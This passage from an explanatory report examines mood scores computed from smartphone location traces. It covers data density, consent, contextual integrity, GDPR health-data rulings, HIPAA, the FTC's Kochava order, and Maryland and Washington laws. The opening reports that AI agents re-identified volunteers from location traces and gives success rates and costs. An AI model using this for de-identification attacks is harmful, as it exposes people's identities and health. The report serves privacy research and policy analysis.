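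The agents correctly named 18 of the 43 people and gave one wrong name. The researchers' web searches had found that only 25 of the 43 could be identified from public sources, and the agents named 72% of those. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. Including failed attempts, each correct name cost about $5.35. A 2007 study by John Krumm used a reverse address lookup on traces from 172 drivers and had a success rate of about 5%.

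The success rate may differ for a broker's real customers. Almost half the volunteers lived in single-household buildings, where an address leads to a name much more easily than in an apartment block. The agents also had the number of homes in each building from Switzerland's national building register. Real traces can be noisier than simulated ones, but they also contain real leisure stops, which could provide further clues. The study had only 43 volunteers, so the exact percentage matters less than the low cost. A buyer could try a thousand traces for about $2,240 and keep the ones that led to a name.

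### Are commercial traces dense enough for a mood score?

A name and a few locations are not enough to calculate mobility features. Zhang and colleagues' research app recorded a position every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, and they excluded any fortnight with more than half of its location data missing. Commercial files usually contain less:

| Data | Average positions per phone per day |
|---|---|
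| Zhang and colleagues' app, with nothing missing | 144 |
| Kochava, according to its marketing | more than 90 |
| Broker file obtained by *New York Times* journalists | about 35 to 46 |
| Gravy Analytics, according to its own claims | about 17 |

The *New York Times* figure is an estimate. Thees and colleagues describe the file as more than 50 billion positions from 12 million phones over a few months, which the range in the table assumes to be three or four. Gravy's average is one position every 85 minutes, about an eighth of the research rate.

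Another commercial dataset looks much denser. In *Reliable Geofence Activation with Sparse and Sporadic Location Measurements*, Nguyen and Krumm (2022) examined one day of data, June 1, 2019, from 1,000 random phones tracked by a company that sells location data. The median time between positions was about 8.5 minutes, slightly shorter than the research interval.

But the median gap can be short even when a trace has long gaps, because many commercial positions are recorded only when someone uses an app. Suppose Maya's navigation app records one position a minute during a 20-minute drive, and her weather app records one more at bedtime. She has more positions than Gravy's average phone and a median gap of one minute, yet her trace doesn't show where she spent the day. *Garden city* (2024) uses simulated movements to demonstrate the problem. A standard clustering algorithm missed, merged or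 split different stops in two traces that had the same expected number of positions but were bunched differently.

Some features would be less affected by this than others. In Barnett and Onnela's test on one volunteer, longer gaps did not make estimates of the maximum distance from home less accurate, but they did affect radius of gyration, a measure of how widely someone moves around their average position. Those gaps came at regular intervals, though, whereas gaps in commercial data depend on how people use their phones. If Maya stops opening apps when she feels low, her trace will have fewer positions in the weeks that matter. The usual rule for finding someone's home also can't be applied if their phone has no positions at night.

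Averages don't show how much data exists for the best-covered phones. Nguyen and Krumm found that the amount of data varied between users, and for their main experiments they used the 1,000 people with the most data that day. If 1% of the billion devices Gravy claimed to cover had traces as dense as a research app's, that would be 10 million phones. The true share is unknown, and so is the number of phones that stay that well covered for two weeks in a row. Coverage can lapse when people delete apps or withdraw location permission, or when a broker loses a supplier.

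We also don't know how accurate a mood score from a broker's file would be. The weak results so far came from research apps or a mood-tracking app, and the broker's sparser data would probably make the scores worse. Drawing inferences from the places a person visits takes far less data, because a few positions inside a clinic can be enough.

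## Judging whether consent is valid

The permission people give an app to use their location meets few of the conditions for valid consent once somebody uses the trace to estimate mood, though a company that trades in location traces can cite it as consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is valid only if people give it freely, for a specific purpose, with enough information and by a clear action, and can withdraw it at any time. Ethics rules for medical research set much the same conditions.

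### What the permission prompt leaves out

When an app requests location access on Android, the prompt names the type of data but not the reason for collecting it, as Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. Apple requires developers to give a reason in the prompt but sets few rules for its content, so the reasons mainly describe benefits. Apple and Google also require developers to describe their data practices in the app stores, but neither company can see what happens to the data on a developer's servers. When someone lets a weather app use their location, the prompt doesn't mention that another company might use the data to calculate a depression score two years later.

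Radway and colleagues tested whether people would decide differently after seeing what software can infer about them. They had 465 US adults install an app that collected contacts, calendar entries, ten photos and the phone's current location. The researchers then used language models to draw five conclusions about each person, such as that someone had ADHD and took Concerta for it. Participants rated 49% of the conclusions accurate and another 17% somewhat accurate. Afterwards, they were less comfortable giving a social media company any of these types of data, including location, and 52% said they would change how they grant permissions.

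This is only indirect evidence about mood scores. The app used a single location rather than a trace, and 2.6% of the conclusions concerned mental health. Participants may also have overstated their concern to please the researchers. But they were comfortable with 66% of the accurate conclusions and only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones, so a company can't assume that people object to a mood score only when it is accurate.

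People with technical training can still be surprised by how much location data reveals. Boutet and Morel (2025), in *I'm Not for Sale*, surveyed 99 engineering students who had taken courses in data science and the basics of the GDPR. All of them knew that location can reveal a workplace, but 10% did not believe it could identify a person. The students then explored sample traces on a website that inferred home, workplace, gender and personality traits, but not mood. More than half were surprised by how much it could infer.

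People also object more to location tracking when they know more about it. In Martin and Nissenbaum's *What Is It About Location?* (2020), nearly 1,400 US adults rated scenarios from −100 ("definitely not OK") to 100 ("definitely OK"). One group read only who had used location data to check whether a person was at a certain place, and how they had obtained the data. This group gave an average rating of −29. A second group also read how long the tracking lasted, and averaged −36. A third group read all of this and what the collector wanted to infer, such as a drinking problem from a visit to a liquor store, and averaged −46.

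Scenarios without a duration scored about the same as those that specified a few minutes. People seem to picture a brief check unless told otherwise, but a depression score typically needs two weeks of tracking. The extra detail mattered most for collectors that people had tolerated at first. The FBI's average fell from about 0 to −36, while commercial services such as Yelp stayed at about −47. Better prompts might change few opinions of commercial tracking, because people already object to it.

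### Who would share their location, and with whom

In mental health surveys, people are divided about sharing phone data. In *The Role of Data Type and Recipient in Individuals' Perspectives*, Nicholas, Shilton and colleagues (2019) surveyed people who had joined a phone-sensing study, about half of whom had symptoms of depression. *Psychiatry Outpatients' Willingness to Share Social Media Posts and Smartphone Data* covers psychiatric patients, and *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis* covers people using psychosis services.

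| People asked | Data | Recipient | Willing or comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 people in a sensing study | Location | Their doctor | 58% |
| The same 211 | Location | Their electronic health record | 50% |
| The same 211 | Location | Family | 46% |
| 201 psychiatry outpatients | Time spent at home | Researchers | 50% |
| The same 201 | Distance traveled | Researchers | 56% |
| 184 psychiatry outpatients | Movement, sleep, call and text data | Their therapist | 67% |
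| 309 users of psychosis services | Data from passive sensing | Researchers | 43% |

In Nicholas and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents were comfortable sharing their mood with their doctor, and 58% were comfortable sharing their location. A clinic that tracked location to estimate mood would be collecting data that patients are less willing to share, when most would tell it their mood directly.

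The length of tracking also matters to consent. Roque and Felt (2025), in *Acceptability of Active and Passive Data Collection Methods for Mobile Health Research*, asked 1,489 US adults how many days, up to 100, they would do various tasks in a hypothetical study. The average was 57 days for daily cognitive tests and 58 for wearing an air-pollution sensor, but 37 for wearing a GPS sensor. Thirty-seven days would be enough for two fortnightly depression scores, but not for the months of data that a personal relapse model needs.

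These figures probably overstate willingness among the general public. Nicholas and colleagues' participants had already agreed to location tracking, and the analysis counted those who said sharing "wouldn't matter" as comfortable. *A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts* describes a study in which 21 of 33 students (64%) shared their GPS history. The researchers asked only students who had chosen a phone app for their depression screening, which excluded 269 others.

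### Purposes nobody had thought of

People can't agree to a specific purpose before anyone has thought of it. The students in StudentLife could not have foreseen that Phan and Le would use a language model more than a decade later to sort the places the students had visited, though that was still research on wellbeing. The broker Gravy Analytics offered at least three years of past location data, so a customer could have run a new depression model on movements recorded before the model existed.

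A consent form can cover future inferences with a phrase such as "to improve our services", but this is so broad that agreeing to it means little. Roque and Felt's respondents were mostly comfortable with researchers using their data to develop algorithms and therapies, but mostly uncomfortable with indefinite use for purposes not yet known. Researchers could respect that distinction by naming the kinds of inference they plan to draw and asking for consent again before adding a new kind.

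Consent also has to be unambiguous. Someone who taps "Allow" clearly agrees to location access, but treating that as agreement to a mood score means guessing what they would have said. Even a clear tap may not count as valid consent if the screen is manipulative, which is why the 2026 Kochava settlement excludes consent obtained through such an interface, according to Notice & Comment's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*.

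### Refusing, and changing one's mind

Consent is free only if people can refuse without suffering for it. An employee whose manager offers a "wellbeing app" may worry that refusing will look like hiding a problem, whatever the manager promises. The EU now bans digital labor platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state, even if the workers consent.

Insurance discounts also put pressure on people to share their data. Suppose an insurer charges less to customers who share their location and receive a low depression score. Those who expect a low score sign up first. The insurer can then assume that the remaining customers are more depressed than average and raise their premiums, which pushes the healthiest of them to sign up. Eventually, the insurer can infer almost as much from a customer's refusal as from their data. When Roque and Felt asked what control people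 expected over research data, only 30% chose the ability to share it with their insurer.

People can withdraw a location permission in their phone's settings, but they have to remember that they gave it. In Boutet and Morel's survey, 52 students underestimated how many of their apps had location access. About three quarters had at least one app with access that they used less than once a week, and they usually said they had forgotten about the permission or never thought of removing it. Withdrawing permission stops the collection of new data but doesn't delete copies that a broker has already sold.

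### People who never agreed

Even a perfect consent form protects only the people who sign it. Researchers can train a depression model on volunteers who gave informed and free consent, and a company can then apply the model to anyone whose location trace it obtains. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called this problem "the tyranny of the minority" in 2014, because what a few people disclose lets others infer the same thing about everyone else.

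The minority who volunteer can be tiny. Müller and colleagues trained each of their national models on about 4,200 people. Gravy claimed to cover a billion devices, which would be roughly 240,000 for every volunteer. If one volunteer had refused, the model would have been practically the same. Deleting a volunteer's records afterwards would not change the model unless the researchers retrained it.

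Someone can still avoid a score by withholding their trace from the company, so consent to collection remains useful. But one person's data can reveal things about others. In Radway and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the conclusions concerned "you or someone close to you". Similarly, if Maya, the office worker from the earlier example, starts driving her sister to a psychiatric clinic every Tuesday, the location trace she agreed to share exposes her sister's treatment.

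### Judging the flow of data or the conclusion

Nissenbaum treats consent as one consideration among several. Under her theory of contextual integrity, information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting it comes from. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition under which it is shared. Consent is one such condition, and others include confidentiality, a legal duty and a sale.

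If Maya tells her psychiatrist that she has stopped going out, she shares a symptom in confidence. A broker that sells her employer a score based on the same change alters the sender, the recipient and the terms of sharing, so the sale breaks the norms of health care even if Maya once tapped "Allow". Before deciding whether to reject a flow of information that breaks a norm, Nissenbaum would ask whose interests it serves, how it affects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it helps or harms the purpose of the setting. Patients who expect employers to learn about their symptoms may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of health care.

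The theory is hardest to apply to raw data. Society has norms about diagnoses and symptoms but hardly any about latitude and longitude, and Nissenbaum concedes that bare GPS coordinates seem to fall outside the norms entirely. One could apply the norms to the mood score instead, but by then the company already has the trace. Starting from existing norms is also risky because powerful organizations may have shaped them. For example, if employers track staff for long enough, tracking becomes normal. Nissenbaum hopes her further questions would expose such cases.

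In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, legal and ethics scholars at Oxford, propose regulating the inference itself. Their proposed right covers inferences that invade privacy or could damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. A company would have to show in advance that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference. This would protect people who never consented to anything, and a depression model with an AUC of 0.57 should easily fail the reliability requirement.

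But that requirement protects people less as models improve. An insurer with an accurate depression score would meet it, and the outcome would then depend on whether using the score is "acceptable", which the insurer and its customers disagree about. Even with a right to reasons, a court or regulator would still have to decide that question.

### Good practice in research

In university research, an ethics committee reviews the risks and the consent procedure before anyone takes part. In *Mobility-Based Smartphone Digital Phenotypes for Unobtrusively Capturing Everyday Cognition*, Hackett, Xu and colleagues (2024) tracked 37 older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment, for four weeks. Before starting, as well as asking for a signature, they showed participants examples of the data, gave them a ten-question quiz and went over any wrong answers until the participants understood. The average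 score was 97%. The most common mistake, made by five people, was to think that the app would improve their cognitive functioning.

Participants with more education scored higher on the quiz, and White participants scored higher than Black participants, so a form without a quiz might have left some groups less well informed than others. A participant could get full marks and still misunderstand the main privacy risk, because one statement, evidently meant to be true, was that the app makes its data "unidentifiable and untraceable". Removing names and encrypting files does not achieve this for a detailed location trace, since four points can be enough to single someone out.

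Layered consent first gives people the essential facts, including what their data will be used to infer. It then offers more detail to those who want it and a separate choice for each type of data. This fits Roque and Felt's survey, in which 70% expected to be able to delete everything they had contributed, 65% to delete particular types of data, and 44% to delete a particular moment. Hackett and colleagues let participants leave and have their data deleted at any time. A consent form should also list what deletion cannot remove, such as published averages and copies that other teams hold.

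People may need more than one chance to decide. *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* reports from its interviews that participants' views can shift as they think about risks and benefits they had not considered. Researchers could sensibly renew consent after a week or two, when they can show participants their own traces. A separate study phone is another safeguard. The 106 patients in *The spatiotemporal movement of patients in and out of a psychiatric hospital* explicitly agreed to GPS tracking and carried such a phone for a week, so anyone who wanted privacy for an afternoon could leave it behind and keep using their own phone.

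### When the data suggest a risk of suicide

Researchers who collect mental health data may see signs that a participant is in danger, so they need a plan before recruitment starts. The plan should specify which signs require a response, who checks for them and how often, and who contacts the participant. If someone reports thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9, a clinician should talk to them promptly. A week spent at home is weaker evidence of danger. Suppose 5 of 1,000 participants are in danger, and a model based on location data correctly flags 4 of them but also flags 10% of the others. Only about 4% of its alarms would be correct, so it would be reasonable to respond to an alarm with a phone call rather than an ambulance.

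When participants consent, they should know how the team will respond to signs of a crisis. If nobody checks the data at night, the consent form has to make that clear, because someone in a crisis might otherwise expect help. The form should also explain when the team would break confidentiality. Some people will turn off their phones if they fear that a bad week could lead to a police visit.

Many studies avoid the problem by excluding people at risk. Nicholas and colleagues' participants came from a study that had screened out anyone reporting suicidal thoughts, and the hospital study excluded patients with acute suicidal intent. Excluding these people is responsible if a team can't respond in time, but it leaves little evidence about the patients for whom an alert might matter most.

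### Consent in clinical care

A clinic can meet conditions for valid consent that a data broker can't. While a patient with bipolar disorder is well, she and her psychiatrist can look at her past movements, agree on which changes should prompt a call, and decide who else may see the data. She knows who receives it, could benefit from the tracking and can stop it. Alam and colleagues cite evidence that in schizophrenia a shrinking range of movement and disrupted sleep can precede a relapse by several days, which might leave time to adjust treatment before the patient needs to be hospitalized. A patient may still find it hard to refuse her own psychiatrist, so the clinic should offer the same care if she declines tracking.

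Strict consent rules can interfere with care. If consent lapsed unless patients renewed it every month, someone sinking into depression might ignore the request and lose the monitoring when she needed it. Requiring fresh consent for every new inference could prevent a clinic from testing a better relapse model on old records. It could also make the model less fair, because patients who distrust the health service would be the least likely to reply, leaving little of their data to train it on.

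Patients can decide in advance, while well, whether monitoring should continue if they stop answering. An ethics committee could approve low-risk tests of a new model on old records and require fresh consent before the model's scores reach anyone's doctor. Sharing scores without that consent would need good evidence that acting on them helps patients. There is little reason yet to expect that benefit from location data alone, because one person's movements are only weakly linked to their depression.

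## Deciding which data-protection rules apply

In the European Union, the rules for a mood score depend mainly on what it reveals about a person. In the United States, they depend much more on who holds the data, which state the person lives in and sometimes which buildings the phone has been in.

### Health data under the GDPR

The GDPR covers any location trace that can be linked to a person, and its definition of personal data lists location data as a possible identifier. A company therefore always needs a legal basis to use one, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Article 9 also forbids using special category data, which includes data concerning health, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

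The GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal their health status. Its introductory notes, reproduced in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2024), include past and future health and the risk of disease, whatever the source of the information. A company's record that a customer has a 70% chance of depression therefore looks like health data, even though no doctor was involved. A happiness score of 7 out of 10 is less clear, because people can be unhappy but healthy. A stress score for one bad day at work probably isn't health data, but one sold as a warning of burnout may be.

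The trace behind the score is harder to classify because it contains only positions and times. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has addressed similar questions in three rulings on data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly.

The first was the CJEU's *Case C-184/20* (2022), which lawyers call OT. Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including their partner's name, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. The Court held that data fall under Article 9 if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* points out that the ruling matters for organizations that track location. Deleting the sensitive fields from a database may not be enough if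 a machine-learning model can use other data as a proxy for them.

In *Meta Platforms* (Case C-252/21, 2023), the CJEU considered Facebook's practice of recording users' visits to other websites and apps and linking them to their accounts. Some of those sites dealt with subjects such as health or religion. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the data can reveal sensitive information. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it doesn't matter whether the company wanted that information or whether the information is correct. The Court also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9.

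Visiting a clinic is much like visiting a health website, so a location trace that includes weekly stops at a psychiatric hospital is probably health data. The rest of the trace, including stops at the person's home and supermarket, is probably health data too, unless the company can separate out the hospital stops when it collects the trace.

In the 2024 Lindenapotheke case, a competitor sued a German pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon without asking customers for explicit consent to use their health data. Customers might have been buying for somebody else, and Szpunar, who advised the EU's Court of Justice, had recommended a narrower definition of health data. The Court rejected his view, as Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* reports. According to the passage quoted in Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*,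 the orders were health data even if the medicines were meant for the customers "only with a certain degree of probability and not with absolute certainty".

The CJEU's more recent ruling in *Case C-474/24* (July 14, 2026) sets a limit. Four athletes wanted Austrian anti-doping bodies to remove their names from online notices of their bans. The Court repeated its broad test but held that a doping ban does not in principle reveal anything about health. Even naming the prohibited substance in an athlete's body is "generally insufficient" to do so. The substance's name can become health data when combined with other information, for instance that the athlete takes it for a specific illness but never applied for a medical exemption. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) concludes that the same information can be neutral in one context and sensitive in another.

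### Does a score that is usually wrong reveal health?

Suppose a company in Berlin flags people as depressed using the weaker model from the earlier worked example, where a flag raised the chance of depression only from 10% to 13%.

There is a good argument that the flag is health data anyway. Under Meta Platforms, information can count as sensitive even if it is incorrect. If only correct information counted, the company with the worst model would have the fewest duties, and the healthy people it wrongly labeled would lose their protection. In Lindenapotheke, the court also accepted probability in place of certainty. The GDPR's recitals include disease risk in health data, and risk is always a probability.

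The opposing argument is that data can reveal something about health only if they contain some information about it. In Lindenapotheke, the doubt was about who would take the medicine, whereas with the weak model it is unclear whether the person is ill at all. If a drug in an athlete's body usually isn't enough to reveal their health, a company could argue that three extra percentage points aren't either.

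The broad reading also seems to cover too much. In Müller and colleagues' national sample, demographics predicted depression slightly better than location did. If any statistical link to an illness were enough to make something health data, a customer's age and gender would qualify, and a shoe shop would need an Article 9 exception to record them.

This objection is stronger for the trace than for the score. A company that calculates the score has made the deduction and recorded a claim about one person's mental health. A manager or insurer who later opens the file sees "high risk of depression" and may never learn how unreliable the model is. A score labeled as depression is therefore very probably health data, even if the model is poor.

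The status of an ordinary trace is less certain, because none of the four rulings concerned patterns of movement. A weather app company that stores visits to a home, an office and some shops can argue that any link between those visits and depression is too weak to reveal the condition. It can't rely on a lack of interest in its users' health, since the Meta Platforms ruling made intent irrelevant. A company that feeds the same trace into a depression model is in a weaker position, because it makes the deduction itself. If models improve, a trace that reveals almost nothing about health today could become health data even though its contents haven't changed.

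### What a company then has to do

A company that handles health data needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 as well as an ordinary legal basis. The exceptions don't include a business's legitimate interests or a contract with the customer. They do cover health care under professional secrecy and research with safeguards, so a clinic or university may have options besides consent. A data broker or advertiser would usually need explicit consent. In its 2026 ruling, the CJEU repeated that courts must interpret the exceptions strictly.

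The company must also carry out an impact assessment before it starts if the risks are likely to be high. The GDPR requires one for large-scale use of health data and for systematic automated profiling that leads to significant decisions about people. Anyone seriously assessing the Berlin model would have to justify tracking thousands of people when most of the resulting flags are wrong.

People can ask a company for a copy of their data, including conclusions it has drawn about them. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that a person affected by an automated decision must also get an understandable explanation of how the company used their data to reach it. This could help someone who was wrongly flagged as depressed, if they know which company to ask.

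Courts have recently begun to reject abusive access requests, but an ordinary person has little to fear because the standard of proof for abuse remains high. ICTRecht describes a man who sent about 90 requests to Dutch web shops in a year and a half and claimed €925 in costs within weeks of each one. A Dutch court ruled against him, applying a CJEU ruling that even a first request can be abusive if someone sets it up to make money.

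Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. A company that uses health data in such a decision needs safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A company that sells depression scores to an insurer therefore can't necessarily pass responsibility to the insurer.

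Even if a court decided that a score was not health data, the rest of the GDPR would still apply. The company would need a legal basis and a specific purpose, and could use only the data needed for that purpose. Employers face separate EU rules on emotion recognition and platform work.

### The attempt to narrow Article 9

In November 2025, the European Commission considered undoing much of the Court's broad reading. A leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. A score labeled "depression" might still have qualified, but the location trace behind it probably would not have. A stop at a psychiatric clinic might not have qualified either, because the reason for the visit has to be inferred from the address. The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published on November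 19.

Businesses have reasons to want a narrower rule. Baker McKenzie warns that a shop selling kosher or halal food may be handling data about religion every time it ships an order, and that companies find it hard to tell ordinary products from sensitive ones. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, a commentary on Lindenapotheke, argues that the ruling may deter companies too much and have far-reaching effects on Europe's economy. A broad rule also carries a risk for customers, because if every grocery order came with a request for explicit consent, people would soon stop reading the requests, even the few important ones.

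These arguments are convincing for a grocer with no interest in anybody's religion, but much weaker for a company that obtains a location trace to estimate depression. Limiting the stricter rules to data that directly reveal sensitive information would have helped the company as well as the grocer, because a model that works from movement never needs a direct statement about health. It might be better to leave ordinary records under the ordinary rules until a company uses them to infer something sensitive, which is roughly how laws in Maryland and Washington State work.

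Another change in the published proposal, which could matter more for location traces, would tie the definition of personal data more closely to whether a particular company can identify the person. A broker that holds only advertising identifiers might then claim that its traces fall outside the GDPR altogether, although linking a trace to a name often takes little effort. The proposal can't change the law until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. In July 2026, the CJEU was still applying the broad reading of Article 9.

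### Why HIPAA does not reach app location data

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law of 1996, applies only to health insurers, most health care providers, firms that process medical claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of these. Weather apps, data brokers and advertising companies are usually none of these, so HIPAA doesn't restrict what they do with a location trace or with a depression score they calculate from it.

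The same data can therefore be protected differently depending on who collects them. If a hospital gives patients with bipolar disorder an app that monitors them for signs of relapse, HIPAA covers the location traces, including those held by the company that runs the app for the hospital. If a patient downloads a similar app on her own, HIPAA usually doesn't apply. HIPAA also doesn't generally cover life insurers, or employers in their role as employers.

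The FTC can fill part of this gap. Its main tool against location brokers has been Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair business practices. But the agency's priorities change with its leadership. In 2026, it withdrew a Biden-era policy that required health apps and devices to warn users of data breaches, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*.

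### FTC v. Kochava

The FTC sued Kochava in August 2022 over its sale of location data. In May 2023, Judge Lynn Winmill of the federal court in Idaho dismissed the complaint because it didn't contain enough specific allegations, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. But he allowed the FTC to try again, and it filed a more detailed complaint the following month.

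In February 2024, Winmill let the new complaint go ahead. According to Notice & Comment, he accepted that an invasion of privacy can itself be an injury under Section 5. The FTC also didn't have to show that Kochava's data had already hurt anyone, only that the sales were likely to cause harm. This reasoning could help in a case about mood scores, because someone who loses a job offer over a mood score may never learn why.

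Later in 2024, the FTC added Kochava's subsidiary Collective Data Solutions to the case. Kochava settled a related class action in November 2025. According to the law firm Proskauer, Kochava agreed to filter out sensitive locations and accepted restrictions on using data for machine learning.

The FTC and Kochava filed their own settlement on May 4, 2026, and the order became binding on June 25, when Judge Winmill signed it. Many summaries date it to May. The order lasts ten years, half as long as comparable orders under the Biden administration, and includes no fine.

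Under the FTC's order, the two companies may not sell or share precise location data associated with "Sensitive Locations" in the United States. The definition covers five groups:

1. "medical facilities"
2. "religious organizations"
3. places "predominantly providing education or childcare services to minors"
4. places offering "temporary shelter or social services to homeless, or survivors of domestic violence"
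5. "military or federal law enforcement installations, offices, or buildings"

The ban has an exception for a company that deals directly with the person, has their express consent and uses the data for a service they requested. A broker rarely deals directly with the people it tracks, so the exception should seldom help Kochava.

The Kochava order's list is shorter than the one in the FTC's 2024 order against X-Mode, another location broker. It leaves out prisons, union offices, and services for immigrants and ethnic groups. The signed order does include childcare, although Notice & Comment counts it among the lost categories. The wording on mental health is less clear than before. The X-Mode order named psychiatric hospitals, mental health practitioners' offices and substance abuse treatment centers. The Kochava order refers only to medical facilities, so a broker could argue that a counselor's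 office or a support group in a community hall isn't one.

If a building contains both a sensitive location and an ordinary one, the order lets Kochava link a phone only to the ordinary one. A weekly visit to a therapist above a bank could therefore remain in the data as a visit to the bank. Anyone who has the coordinates and knows the building could still guess the reason for the visit.

The Kochava order banned only selling or sharing sensitive location data, while the X-Mode order also banned using it in products. Notice & Comment, written partly by former FTC officials, argues that the narrower ban lets a broker use the data to sort people into groups without selling the underlying locations.

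### A trace with the clinic removed

An invented example shows what a list of sensitive places can and can't prevent. Tom sees a psychiatrist for one hour a week. In the first week, his phone is stationary for 160 hours, of which he spends 104 at home, 45 at the office, 10 in shops and 1 at the clinic. In the second week, he spends 144 hours at home, 12 at the office, 3 in shops and 1 at the clinic. A broker then deletes every record from the clinic:

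| Mobility feature | Week one | Week two |
|---|---|---|
| Homestay, full trace | 65.0% | 90.0% |
| Homestay, clinic deleted | 65.4% | 90.6% |
| Entropy, full trace | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Entropy, clinic deleted | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Deleting the clinic records stops a buyer from seeing that Tom is probably in psychiatric treatment. That is a real gain, because a clinic visit can reveal more about one person than a weak mood score. But the deletion hardly changes the mobility features. Tom's time at home still rises by about 25 percentage points and his entropy still falls by about 0.45, so a depression model would produce much the same result for him.

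Adding more places to the list would not solve this problem. Tom's home is the most important place for calculating homestay, and a broker that deleted everybody's home would have little left to sell. Notice & Comment makes a similar point about stalkers, who don't need to know that a woman went to a shelter if they can work out her routine from a week of coffee shop visits.

One rule in the Kochava order applies to every place. The companies must check that people consented to the collection, use and disclosure of all location data that come from outside suppliers, and must stop using data that fail the check. This could remove Tom's whole trace from the market. But if he agreed to clear wording about the use and sale of his location, the companies could keep the trace even if nobody had mentioned depression.

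Section 5 may apply beyond this one order. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, wrote in 2024 that a company breaks the law if it collects data without consent, sorts people into categories and sells the categories. His statement, quoted by Proskauer, would cover a list of people with high depression scores even if every score came from visits to homes and shops, but it offers no protection once a company has valid consent.

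### State bans on selling precise geolocation

Maryland, Oregon, Virginia, Connecticut and New Jersey ban the sale of precise geolocation data wherever the phone has been, so the records of Tom's home and office have the same protection from sale as the records of his clinic. These states' privacy laws generally count a position as precise if it locates someone to within 1,750 feet (about 530 meters).

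Maryland's law took effect on October 1, 2025, but doesn't apply to anything companies did with data before April 1, 2026, which is why summaries give different dates. It bans the sale of sensitive data, including precise geolocation, even with the person's consent. For example, a weather app can't sell a record of a Maryland resident's movements even if she taps "Allow". The law also forbids collecting or using sensitive data unless doing so is strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested.

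Oregon's ban, which also has no consent exception, took effect on January 1, 2026. Virginia's ban, adopted in April 2026, took effect on July 1. Connecticut's governor signed that state's ban, part of Senate Bill 4, on May 27. Proskauer describes such laws as moving beyond consent toward outright restrictions on sales, with limited exceptions.

The bans also depend on what counts as a sale. Virginia's privacy law counts only exchanges for money. If an app maker gave location data to an analytics company in return for free software, the Virginia ban might not apply. The other four states also count exchanges for other things of value.

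A sales ban doesn't stop a company from calculating mood scores from traces it collected itself. In Oregon, Virginia, Connecticut and New Jersey, the company would generally need consent, because their privacy laws treat precise geolocation as sensitive data. Maryland's test is stricter, and the company would have to show necessity. A company offering a relapse alert at a patient's request could probably meet that test, but a weather app calculating depression scores for advertisers almost certainly could not.

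The company might also try to sell the scores instead of the traces, since a score contains no coordinates. Maryland's law covers the scores because its ban on sales also applies to health data, which includes any personal data that a company uses to identify someone's mental health status. Virginia's list of sensitive data includes only a mental or physical health "diagnosis", and a seller could argue that an estimated risk of depression isn't one.

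Some states are also making it easier for people to have entire records deleted. California residents can use a state system to send one deletion request to all registered data brokers. Connecticut must set up a similar portal by July 1, 2028, and brokers there will start using it that October, according to Proskauer. A broker that has deleted a whole trace can no longer use it to draw inferences from places or patterns.

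### Washington's rule on inferred health data

Washington's My Health My Data Act applies to health information that HIPAA leaves out. Its main duties took effect on March 31, 2024, and small businesses had until June 30 to comply. The act covers location data that could reasonably indicate an attempt to get health services, such as a record of weekly hour-long visits to a clinic. It also bans certain uses of virtual boundaries around health care facilities, including tracking people who enter.

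The act also counts information as health data if a company derives it from nonhealth information and uses it to link a person to a health condition. The definition mentions inferences made by algorithms and machine learning. A depression score that a company calculates from Tom's time at home and at the office therefore fits the definition closely.

A company needs consent to collect or share such data unless this is necessary for something the person requested. To sell the data, it needs a separate signed authorization, which expires after a year. Residents can sue under the state's consumer protection law without waiting for a regulator to act.

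A company with a poor model could argue, as it might in Europe, that a score that is usually wrong doesn't identify anyone's health status. The Washington wording makes this argument harder, because it is enough that the company uses the information to associate a person with a condition. A company that lists Tom as at risk of depression has made that association whether or not he is depressed.

But the act does not treat a trace of Tom's home, office and shops as health data until someone uses it to infer something about his health. A broker could sell the trace to a company that calculates scores, and the act's consent rules would then apply to the buyer. Maryland's law would block both the sale of the trace and most uses of it to infer mood.

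This is how the rules apply to Tom's trace after the broker has deleted the clinic:

| Rule | Selling the trace | Calculating a depression score from it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Needs a legal basis | Very probably needs explicit consent or another Article 9 exception |
| HIPAA | Doesn't restrict a broker | Applies only to health care providers, health insurers and their contractors |
| Kochava order | Allowed after a check that Tom consented | Allowed after the same check |
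| Maryland | Banned | Allowed only if strictly necessary for a service Tom requested |
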